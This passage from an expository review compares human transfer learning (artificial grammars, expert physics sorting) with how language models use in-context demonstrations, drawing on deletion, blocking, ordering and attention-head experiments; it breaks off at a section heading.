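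Knowlton and Squire (1996) report that patients with amnesia classify new strings as well as other people do, so people don't rely on conscious memory of the list for this task. Knowlton and Squire acknowledge that people could still be using either unconscious rules or unconscious traces of particular strings.

### How much new letters prove

Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argued that success with new letters does not show that people have stored rules. One of their two objections was that most studies had compared people with chance, not with others who had never seen the training strings. Untrained people sometimes beat chance too, scoring 56% in one study, 57% in another and as much as 60% in unpublished work. Some strings may have been familiar already, since the grammatical ones included MTV and MTM, the initials of the actress Mary Tyler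 Moore. People can also learn during the test. In one standard set of test strings, every grammatical string begins with V or M, but 8 of the 25 ungrammatical ones don't. Six of those eight were among the ten that untrained people found easiest to reject.

Their remedy was to train two groups on different grammars and give both the same test, with half the items from each grammar. This is easy to do with a model, using a second context whose tariff charges the extra 2 for consonants instead of vowels. The correct and incorrect entries in the table above then swap, so a model that merely finds some entries more plausible than others will gain nothing overall. Redington and Chater also wanted an untrained group, to check whether people could tell the two grammars apart without training.

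People still show some transfer in well-controlled experiments. In one experiment by Altmann, Dienes and Goode, people who had studied letter strings classified sequences of musical tones with 56% accuracy, compared with 49% for people without that training. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain by how the strings looked.

Redington and Chater also made their case by building programs that stored only fragments of the training strings, with no rules, and still transferred. Given a string in new letters, such a program looks for a way to replace each new letter with a different old one so that every fragment is familiar. If it has stored VX and XV, it accepts BFBF, since B can stand for V and F for X. It rejects BFFB, because any replacement would leave a double letter and it has stored none. A program that stored triples of letters, and noted which ones began a string, scored 69%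 on Brooks and Vokey's materials in new letters, compared with 56% for people. Programs that stored only pairs scored 50%.

These programs do abstract, but only when they are tested. Similarly, when a model with demonstrations in its context succeeds on new symbols, its success shows that it has related patterns to each other, but gives little evidence about whether it had a rule before it saw the question.

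Researchers also disagree about which patterns people can transfer to new vocabulary. Gómez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt found in *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning* (2000) that people transferred only if the grammar contained repeated elements, even when they knew a good deal about the order of the original symbols. *Two modes of transfer in artificial grammar learning* found transfer from order alone, but this weakened more than analogy from repetitions when the statistics of the language changed. A tester who replaces words with invented symbols should therefore check whether repetitions alone would give the answer.

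### How experts sort problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to group the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. Both sets of students made between eight and nine groups on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law. The doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

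The problems in that study had not been chosen to separate objects from laws, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new ones that roughly crossed the two. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end, and needed different laws. A novice sorted entirely by surface features, and put two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their stories mentioned energy. A physics professor departed from the intended grouping on one problem and a graduate student on four. These results describe individuals, and later findings were more mixed. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, confirmed that experts relied mostly on the underlying principle, but found that surface resemblance still harmed their judgments and that novices could use principles. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of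 Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, reused some of the original problems and got results that differed from Chi's.

Experts who sort problems by principle could also be relying on stored cases. They might remember thousands of problems and compare them by the law that solved each one. The experiments show which features experts compare, and a useful memory of past cases would have to index those features.

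### Kinds of distance

"New letters" and "new problems" are both forms of transfer, and it isn't obvious which is further from the original. Barnett and Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that a century of dispute over far transfer made little progress because researchers compared studies that tested different kinds of transfer. They propose nine dimensions for classifying transfer, three for what transfers and six for the setting. The examples here apply these dimensions to the tariff.

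| Dimension | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | a set procedure or a general principle | this tariff, or the idea of a rate plus a surcharge |
| Performance change | speed, accuracy or approach | fewer wrong fees |
| Memory demands | how much the learner must recall unprompted | the question does or doesn't mention the tariff |
| Knowledge domain | the subject | ferry fares instead of parcels |
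| Physical context | the place | a classroom or a post office |
| Temporal context | the delay | the same session or a later one |
| Functional context | the purpose | an exercise or a real invoice |
| Social context | alone or with others | one clerk or a team |
| Modality | the form of the material | a typed list or a photographed label |

Barnett and Ceci argue against estimating a single effect size for far transfer, because transfer tests vary along so many dimensions. Anyone who claims that a model "transfers" likewise needs to specify at least the dimensions on which the test differed from the demonstrations. Physical context matters little for a language model, but memory demands matter a lot, since a prompt that reminds the model to use its notes removes the need to remember to use them.

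Pan and Bjork (2020) define learning by two results, retention over weeks or years and transfer to other situations. Neither is visible during practice, when a teacher sees only performance. Soderstrom and Bjork's review *Learning versus performance* (2015) collects evidence that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. People and animals can learn with no visible change in what they do, and they can improve during practice but keep little of the improvement. Some ways of practising even have opposite effects on performance and learning. For example, doing one type of problem in a block tends to produce better scores in the session than mixing several types, but worse scores on a later test.

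Bjork (2009) explains this by distinguishing storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. Recent practice raises retrieval strength, which can make weak learning look solid. A model with its demonstrations still in the context is an extreme case of high retrieval strength, because everything it was shown is still available. Its rising score over a run of similar problems measures performance, and the test of learning has to come afterwards, on different problems. It is also possible to underestimate learning, because a set of notes that doesn't help on the next problem may still help on a less similar one later.

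### Can retrieval be a skill?

Retrieval can seem like the opposite of skill, because a skilled person can deal with cases they have never met, while retrieval only returns what is already stored. On this view, a learner that works by retrieval has no skill, however well it scores.

Logan's results challenge the opening premise. An adult who knows at once that 7 + 5 is 12 is better at addition than a child who counts to the answer, and Logan attributes this advantage to retrieval. Much of what people call skill consists of doing familiar things quickly and reliably. The premise about retrieval is also too strong, because stored cases can be used to classify new items. Nosofsky's formula classifies objects that nobody has stored, and Redington and Chater's programs classified strings made of letters they had never been given.

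A narrower claim about distant cases still holds. Fast, accurate answers to practised problems may be a skill, but they are not evidence of a skill that will transfer. The people in the alphabet experiment could always go back to counting when the letters changed. If they had known only their 80 equations, they would have had nothing to retrieve for K + 3. The instance theory also predicts poor transfer, so its supporters and opponents can agree on this point.

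A retrieving system could also succeed on distant cases, because distance depends on how the learner describes each case. If the learner subtracts the vowel surcharge from each fee and divides by the weight, all four listed parcels come out at 3. Under that description, Accra at 9 kg is close to the listed parcels, and the learner can retrieve the 3, multiply by 9, add 2 and get 29. But finding the right description is most of what people mean by abstraction. Success on distant cases therefore shows that the learner abstracted something, either at storage or at the test, but doesn't rule out retrieval as part of the method.

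Failure on cases far from the stored examples also has limited significance. If every parcel a post office handles weighs between 2 and 7 kg, a learner with a long enough list of past prices may price them all correctly by comparing each with parcels of similar weight. Failing on a 9 kg parcel would show that the learner's ability doesn't extend beyond that range, but this matters only if heavier parcels might arrive or the rates might change.

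## Adding, removing and reordering examples in a long prompt

A tester can take out or move any demonstration in a language model's context and then ask the same question again. The removal test that Hu and colleagues ran on training data is therefore simple to run on a prompt. Psychologists can choose which cases people study, but they can't delete one from memory afterwards.

### More demonstrations, and better-chosen ones

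*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of many-shot prompts, according to *AdapShot* (2026), and found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) note that the study tested only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model improved at mathematics and at translation tasks in Kurdish and Tamil.

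Gains like these don't show how a model used the demonstrations. With more parcels on the postal list, a nearest-case learner has closer matches and a rule learner has fewer candidate rules left, so both improve. Demonstrations may also help by bringing out text the model memorised in training. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that demonstrations do bring out such text, most effectively when they contain inputs without labels. Where demonstrations raised a model's score, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text that surfaced. This correlation doesn't prove that the memorised text caused the gains, but many-shot experiments mostly use public datasets, so that explanation is hard to rule out.

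Bertsch and colleagues looked more closely at the effect of extra demonstrations, using five classification datasets in which a model sorts questions or customers' messages into between 6 and 151 categories, depending on the dataset. Banking-77, for example, has 77 labels such as "lost or stolen card" and "top up failed". The main models were small, with about 7 billion weights each. In a version of Llama-2 adapted to long contexts, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five datasets. The models could output only valid labels, so this gain can't come from demonstrations merely moving answers into the permitted set, which was one of the effects that Long and colleagues measured.

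Some of the gain may still come simply from covering more labels. If Banking-77's labels are equally common, ten random demonstrations have about a 12% chance of including the right one, while a thousand would contain about 13 examples of each.

Bertsch and colleagues also compared random demonstrations with ones that a search program picked for sharing words with the test message. On Banking-77, the picked demonstrations scored 51.5 points higher when the prompt held one demonstration, but only 4.9 points higher when it held 1,500.

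Choosing similar examples helps less in long prompts, but this does not show that similarity has stopped mattering, because a learner that uses nothing but similarity shows the same pattern. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a simulation of such a learner, a nearest-neighbour program. With four demonstrations, its error was 0.349 if they were random and 0.084 if a search had picked them. With 256, the errors were 0.102 and 0.027. The gap shrinks because a large random set already contains some close cases.

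The same explanation could account for the results in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), which covers 18 datasets and three larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B). Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the question was significantly better than choosing them at random in only 5 of 54 comparisons.

Another approach is to give a language model and a nearest-neighbour program the same demonstrations and compare their answers. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) did this on six datasets with up to 30 demonstrations. With ten, GPT-4o-mini classified 89% of news articles correctly and the program 88%, and they mostly chose the same labels. This agreement is weaker evidence that they work alike than it looks, because two classifiers with those scores must agree on at least 77% of the articles however they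 work. On sentences from film reviews, the model scored 92% and the program only 72%. Agreement was higher where the demonstrations were more relevant to the question. Where they were less relevant, Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest, the models probably fell back on what they knew from training.

*MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model given extra training on tables of data. The model then received 8 to 512 rows as demonstrations, without the column names that might have triggered recall. Its accuracy was more than 4% higher, in relative terms, than that of simple nearest-neighbour programs, which predict by a vote among the most similar rows. So a language model can learn more from a set of examples than similarity alone provides, at least after training for that purpose.

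### Cutting the connections between demonstrations

Language models that use attention compute a set of numbers for each token, drawing on information from earlier tokens. The numbers for the 900th demonstration can therefore reflect the 899 before it, so the model could in principle refine its representation of the task with each demonstration. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether this refinement is necessary.

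The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks of equal size. While processing a block, the model could attend only to that block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. While processing the test message at the end, it could still attend to every demonstration. The researchers then varied the block size and compared the accuracy with that of the unrestricted model on the same demonstrations.

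On Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95% of the unrestricted model's performance, and the other datasets needed blocks of a similar size. With fewer than 10 demonstrations per block, performance was close to zero. The researchers also kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. This made the model worse when the blocks were tiny, but greatly improved accuracy once each block held about 10 demonstrations.

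Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model mainly uses attention to retrieve relevant demonstrations when it reaches the test message, and that a longer prompt helps because it contains more of them. If the model had been gradually learning better boundaries between the categories, preventing distant demonstrations from attending to each other should have hurt performance more.

The inference is reasonable for these datasets, but it doesn't rule out abstraction. With blocks of 50, a demonstration can still draw on as many as 199 others. The test message can draw on every demonstration, so the model could combine them when it processes that message. It might process the parcels on the postal list almost separately and work out the tariff only when asked about Accra, much as Redington and Chater's programs did their abstracting at the test. Zou and colleagues object that the experiment covers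 only classification, and that blocking may have an unfair advantage because it gives access to more demonstrations. The second objection applies to the comparison between one block and many, but not to the 95% figure, where both versions had the same demonstrations.

If the model looked up each demonstration independently, the order would make no difference. Random reshuffling did matter less as prompts grew, changing fewer than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy on the 151-label dataset fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations, even though every demonstration was still in the prompt. They suggest that the model needs to process each demonstration near others with different labels.

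*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed up on both results. It used Llama-2 and varied what each block of 50 demonstrations could attend to.

| What a block can attend to | Accuracy on Banking-77 |
|---|---|
| Everything before it | 81% |
| Itself, the first block and the preceding blocks nearby | 80% |
| Itself and the first block | 34% |
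| Itself only | 2% |

The last figure is barely above the 1.3% expected from guessing among 77 labels, so fifty demonstrations don't give one another enough context unless the model can also reach the neighbouring blocks. But accuracy may have collapsed because the model was never trained to work with those connections missing, rather than because it lacked information about the task. Xiao and colleagues note that other systems have used a similar pattern after additional training. If accuracy survives a cut, the model didn't need the connection, but a collapse may only mean that the cut disrupted the model.

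Their other result agrees with the label-sorting experiment. Grouping similar demonstrations in the same block, instead of grouping them at random, lowered accuracy on Banking-77 from 82.0% to 69.6%. The model seems to retrieve an entry that it has already interpreted by comparing it with contrasting ones, not just a line of stored text.

Bertsch and colleagues also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the 151-label dataset with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations. Accuracy levelled off early. The models' outputs weren't restricted to the dataset's labels, and part of their improvement came from producing fewer labels that didn't exist.

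### Deleting the most similar tenth

Blocking requires access to a model's internals, and all of those results concern classification. Zou and colleagues devised a measure that anyone can apply to any task by editing the prompt. They remove the 10% of demonstrations that share the most words with the test question and record the model's score. Then they restore those, remove the 10% that share the fewest, and record the score again. The sample learning ratio, or SLR, is the second score divided by the first, averaged over seven context lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

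SLR = (1/7) Σ (score without the least similar 10%) ÷ (score without the most similar 10%)

For example, if a model scores 0.80 without the least similar demonstrations and 0.64 without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 0.80 ÷ 0.64 = 1.25. Removing the most similar demonstrations lowered the score more, so the model was probably relying on them. A ratio of 1 means it made no difference which tenth the tester removed.

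Across six models, the ratio was clearly above 1 for every classification task and for one supposed reasoning task that resembles classification, naming a geometric shape from its drawing commands. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, summarizing news articles, matching brackets, finding errors in translations and answering science questions. Zou and colleagues call the first kind "similar-sample learning" and the second "all-sample learning", because they think a model must draw on all the demonstrations if no particular ones matter. Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, has 5 tasks of the first kind and 11 of the second.

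Removing the most similar demonstrations also tends to remove the right label. If the question is about a stolen card, most of the deleted messages are probably about stolen cards too, and accuracy might fall just because the label has become rare in the prompt. To check this, Zou and colleagues replaced the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones that had the same labels. Classification tasks still had ratios above 1, but the drop in performance was smaller. So the loss of labels explains part of the original effect, with the rest due to the loss of close matches.

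They also tried keeping only the most similar tenth of the examples. On Banking-77 and the 151-label dataset, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B did almost as well with that tenth as with all the examples, especially in long contexts. For classification, then, the deletion and blocking results both suggest that a small set of close matches accounts for most of the performance. But a tenth of a 64,000-token prompt is still a few hundred short messages, enough for a learner to find patterns in.

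A ratio near 1 is harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't use its demonstrations will also have a ratio near 1. The table below gives invented scores for four learners that all get 80% with the full prompt. The last column gives their scores when most of the demonstrations are replaced with copies of the first few.

| Learner | No demonstrations | Without most similar 10% | Without least similar 10% | SLR | First few repeated |
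|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares cases | 10% | 64% | 80% | 1.25 | 30% |
| Extracts a rule | 10% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Learns only the form of the answer | 10% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 80% |
| Ignores the demonstrations | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 80% |

Only the case comparer has a distinctive ratio. A no-context control can identify the learner that ignores its demonstrations, but it can't distinguish extracting the rule from learning the form of the answer. Repeating an example can distinguish them, because a few copies are enough to show the form but may not be enough to identify the rule.

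Zou and colleagues ran the repetition test on Llama-3.1-70B. Their "global context index" is 1 minus the score with repeated demonstrations divided by the score with new ones, again averaged over context lengths. The rule learner in the table would get 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.63, and the last two learners would get 0. In the actual results, new demonstrations gave higher scores than repeated ones for mathematics, summaries, brackets, translation errors and science questions with worked explanations. They made no difference for sorting words alphabetically, for two sets of school science questions or for harder science questions without explanations. For those tasks, a ratio near 1 is not evidence that the model was learning from all the demonstrations.

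Zou and colleagues dropped two of these tasks and call the remaining nine "strong" all-sample tasks. Long prompts helped little on these nine, even though the models seemed to draw on the whole set of demonstrations. Llama-3.1-70B's average score rose from 45.5 with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations to 49.8 with 32,000, while on the similar-sample tasks it rose from 38.8 to 76.6. At 128,000 tokens, Llama's score on the nine tasks fell to 13.9, and on mathematics problems it often repeated itself in loops. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more on the nine tasks, from 58.3 to 65.1, but it had reached that level by 8,000 tokens. A few demonstrations may have been enough for the models to identify a task they could already do, which theorists call task recognition as opposed to task learning.

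Prior knowledge can also hide a strong dependence on similar demonstrations. Suppose the model in the worked example, which scores 0.80 without the least similar demonstrations and 0.64 without the most similar ones, scores 0.60 with no demonstrations. Its gains over that control are 0.20 and 0.04, a fivefold difference, but the ratio of the raw scores is only 1.25. Anyone using the measure should publish the no-context score next to it.

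The ratio also depends on how similarity is measured. Shared words are a good guide to whether two bank messages have the same label, but a poor guide to whether two geometry problems are solved by the same method. If the tester uses shared words to choose which geometry problems to delete, the ratio could be near 1 even for a model that relies heavily on problems with the same method. Similarly, when Chi and colleagues asked people to sort physics problems, undergraduates grouped them by surface features, while doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them.

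### Worked solutions to reasoning problems

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which each demonstration includes a chain of thought, the steps that lead to the answer. These demonstrations are long, so the prompts held at most 128 of them. The problems came from mathematics and detective stories.

More demonstrations helped reasoning models, but they didn't reliably help non-reasoning models and often made them worse. On geometry, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less thinking per problem. With thinking switched off, its accuracy with 128 demonstrations fell to 65.8%.

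To test retrieval, the researchers gave five models either the demonstrations whose questions most resembled the test question or those that resembled it least. The similar demonstrations were consistently better on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and the detective stories they were consistently worse than either the dissimilar ones or the original, unselected set. For example, one test question asks for a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. A search program picked a demonstration that also involves right-angled triangles, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles that the test triangle doesn't have, so a model that follows it will go wrong.

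Chung and colleagues conclude that the models are learning at the time of the test rather than matching patterns. The result is evidence against matching based on the wording of the question, but not against matching based on method, because the experiment never selected demonstrations by method. A tester could separate the two with the crossed design that Brooks and Vokey used for letter strings. This would mean independently varying whether a demonstration resembles the question in wording and whether it uses the same method, then seeing which one the model's accuracy depends on.

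Their second experiment tests more directly what the model takes from the solutions. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with a copy of the first one, so 127 of the 128 demonstrations had reasoning from a different question.

| Model | Solutions | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | all copies of the first | 57.6% | 65.8% |
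| Qwen3-14B | correct | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | all copies of the first | 67.0% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues cite the lower scores with incorrect solutions at 128 demonstrations as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures. But the scores were only 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points lower, and most of the improvement from additional demonstrations didn't depend on correct solutions. The smaller model gained 9.4 points when the solutions were correct and 8.1 when they were not, while the larger model gained 6.9 and 3.6. Something other than the procedures produced much of the benefit, perhaps the pairs of questions and answers, or memorised material of the sort that Golchin and colleagues describe.

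The length of the solutions could also explain a change in scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised the mathematics scores of several models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On harder problems, however, demonstrations could limit how long the models reasoned. Copying a single solution 127 times changes the mix of lengths as well as the content. Shuffling the solutions among the questions would be better, because it keeps every length and changes only which solution goes with which question.

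Another finding casts doubt on the idea that the models learn from correct examples. Models did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's own, even when all the self-written solutions had reached wrong answers. With 16 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B solved 35.6% of the geometry problems after seeing its own wrong solutions and 23.6% after seeing the correct ones. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily, and wrong solutions do contain many sound steps. But it is just as plausible that unfamiliar solutions disrupt a weak model, while its own have no effect. A score with no demonstrations would help decide between these explanations.

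That control matters even more for strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without worked solutions and found that the solutions didn't improve strong models' mathematical reasoning. The solutions mainly affected the format of the answer, and the models tended to ignore their content. If so, a stronger model can look more like a rule learner on the deletion test just because it depends less on the demonstrations.

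### Whether sensitivity to order is a sign of learning

Chung and colleagues also reason that the order of the demonstrations should matter if the model uses them like a course of lessons, but not if it uses them like a reference list. They put the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. It varied little on classification in long prompts, but on reasoning problems they report that it varied more as the number of demonstrations grew.

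When they repeated the experiment with a new set of demonstrations, the results only partly supported this finding. With the dataset's solutions, the spread between orders was larger in the longest prompts than in the shortest for three of four models. The exception was Qwen3-14B, where it fell from 0.86 to 0.76 points. With solutions the models wrote themselves, the spread shrank for three of the four. These spreads are also rough estimates, because each is based on only five orders.

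To find out which orders work well, the researchers turned each demonstration into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so that an order traces a path through the points. Smoother paths went with higher accuracy. They then wrote a program that looks for a path without sharp turns, and compared it with one that makes the turns sharp but still keeps similar demonstrations near each other. The comparison included GPT-5.2, the most recent model in the study. These are the results for geometry:

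| Demonstrations | GPT-5.2, smooth order | GPT-5.2, abrupt order | Qwen3-14B, smooth order | Qwen3-14B, abrupt order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.4% | 72.7% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 73.9% | 67.9% | 66.8% |
| 64 | 76.8% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| 128 | 75.1% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 71.8% |

The smooth order is better in every row, so order does affect these models. For Qwen3-14B, the advantage is larger in the longer prompts, as the theory of a growing curriculum effect would predict. For GPT-5.2, the advantage falls from 7.7 points to 0.6, and the model's score in the smooth order gets worse as demonstrations are added. With the geometry demonstrations in their original order, GPT-5.2, the stronger model, gained nothing from the extra ones, scoring 76.0% with 16 and 75.8% with 128. On the detective stories, however, extra demonstrations improved its score from 80.5% to 85.7%.

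Even a reliable effect of order would be ambiguous. Order can matter to a learner, since people learn better from some sequences than others. But the four parcels on the postal list imply the same tariff in any order, so a model that had fully extracted it would price Accra at 29 every time. Sensitivity to order is therefore at least as much a sign of incomplete abstraction as of learning. It can also have a mechanical cause. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that copy labels from matching demonstrations give more weight to those near the end of the prompt, while other parts counteract this. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the average result unchanged, but on half of the individual prompts it changed the model's odds of choosing one label over another by more than a factor of 2.7. Testers who report only average accuracy can miss changes of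 that size.

### Repetitions on newer models

Apart from GPT-5.2, the models in these experiments are far behind the best ones of late 2026, but the basic finding that more examples help has held up in at least one new setting. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) tested two leading video generators, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, on tasks such as solving mazes and estimating depth. Error rates fell with more examples in the prompt, although Seedance 2.5 also became more prone to interference between examples. Like Agarwal and colleagues' results, these show that examples help but not how.

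No one appears to have published the blocking or deletion experiments on the strongest language models of late 2026. Blocking requires changing the attention inside the model, which outside researchers can't do when the developer keeps the weights private. Deletion requires only editing the prompt. Finding a suitable task is harder, because demonstrations can't improve a model's results on test problems it already solves without them.

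## What happens inside the model when it uses examples

Editing a prompt shows which demonstrations a model depends on, but different computations can produce the same answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also track how information moves between tokens and switch off parts of the model to see which answers change.

### Attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and update it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The head then adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the current token's vector:

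update to token i = Σ αᵢₛ vₛ (over every token s up to i)

Here αᵢₛ is the weight that token i gives to token s, and vₛ is the information the head takes from s. The formula resembles exemplar models of human classification, which weigh stored cases by similarity. But after the first layer, each vector already combines information from several tokens, so the result can be more than an average of stored answers.

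Researchers have worked out what some heads do. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. Suppose the context reads A B C A B and the model must predict the next token. A head in an early layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for C records that C came after B. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to give C a high weight, which makes C more probable as the next token. On the postal list, this mechanism could return 14 for a repeated Oslo parcel, just as the copier does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models but keeps the same core principle.

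Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace each head's output, one head at a time, with its recorded average. A head scores highly if this makes the correct answer more probable. The sum of the high-scoring heads' average outputs is a function vector.

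*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, can complete sequences in which the third item repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time on ABA and 11% on ABB. Adding a function vector, averaged over many prompts with ten examples each, raised these figures to 86% and 89%, while random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%. An average over many prompts is unlikely to have worked by supplying the items from any one of them, so the result is good evidence of something more abstract than stored text.

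### Disabling each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with that head's average output over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

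Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads still did more harm than disabling random ones. But many heads behave partly like both kinds, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, disabling one kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind active. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, but in models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads now lowered it about as little as disabling random ones.

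Earlier research had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because it measured in-context learning differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in most of their models. Ordinary text often repeats itself, so copying helps a model predict later tokens even if it doesn't help with a demonstrated task. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three newer models of about 3 billion weights. The two models that reused layers, by copying them during training or running them repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than the standard model.

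The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for improving answers on demonstrated tasks but select induction heads by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selecting and testing heads, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also identifies candidate function-vector heads that work against the correct answer, so the category is mixed.

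Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggested that learning to copy might help models develop the more abstract mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs to learn copying before it can develop other kinds of in-context learning. They trained a model with a billion weights in the usual way and another that got no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by induction, which were 31.7% of the total. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower in relative terms. They then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers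 don't appear in the context, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo".

| Demonstrations | Usual training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as normal | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the same answer as the test item | 15.1% | 22.1% |

So these tasks don't require strong copying. The usual model's lower score in the second row also shows that it had gotten some answers right by copying them from the prompt. The main results come from one training run per method, accuracy was low throughout, and the altered training weakened induction heads but didn't eliminate them.

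The work on function vectors may all concern task recognition rather than task learning. A model that answers "Cairo" learned Egypt's capital in training, so its function vector may only select a skill it already had. The title of the Gemma study similarly describes examples as amplifying a "latent" circuit. To show that a model can build a representation of a new rule, researchers would need to repeat these experiments with one like the postal tariff.

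### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Models can also copy at the level of meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish the token induction heads described above from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. For example, when a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it stores as several tokens, its token heads attend to the next token, "window", while its concept heads attend to the last token, "ane", whose vector holds information about the whole word.

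The researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which the model had to continue by copying or translating the first or by giving synonyms or antonyms. They then disabled each kind of head. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense | fails | unaffected |
| Copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
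| Translate, give synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | much worse |

Two other models gave similar results, but in Pythia the effect of disabling token heads was less clear. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and asked Llama-2-7b to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence, changing the word order and leaving out a phrase. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short program, wrote a different one that did the same thing.

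In another experiment, researchers moved the outputs of concept heads from one prompt to another. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word meaning "child", and the second for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. After the transfer, the model answered the second prompt with the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Concept heads therefore seem to carry the word's meaning, and function-vector heads the task to perform on it.

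This looks a lot like verbatim and gist memory. The two routes work in parallel, and either can fail without the other. A model without token heads resembles the listeners in Sachs's experiment, who forgot the wording of a sentence but remembered its meaning. Feucht and colleagues instead compare the two routes to reading. Some people with brain injuries can no longer sound out words but can still access their meanings, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

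Concept heads match gist only partly. They copy the meaning of one word at a time, whereas gist also includes what a set of experiences has in common, such as the theme of a list of words about sleep. A model could copy the meaning of every entry on the postal list without working out the tariff. The two kinds of head also read from the same intact text, so the experiment has no equivalent of memory for wording fading faster than memory for meaning.

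Researchers can also simulate the forgetting that conjoint recognition needs by disabling token heads. The list stays in the context, but the model should fail more often to retrieve the exact words. This would be closer to human forgetting than replacing the list with a note.

### When the demonstrations suggest a different pattern

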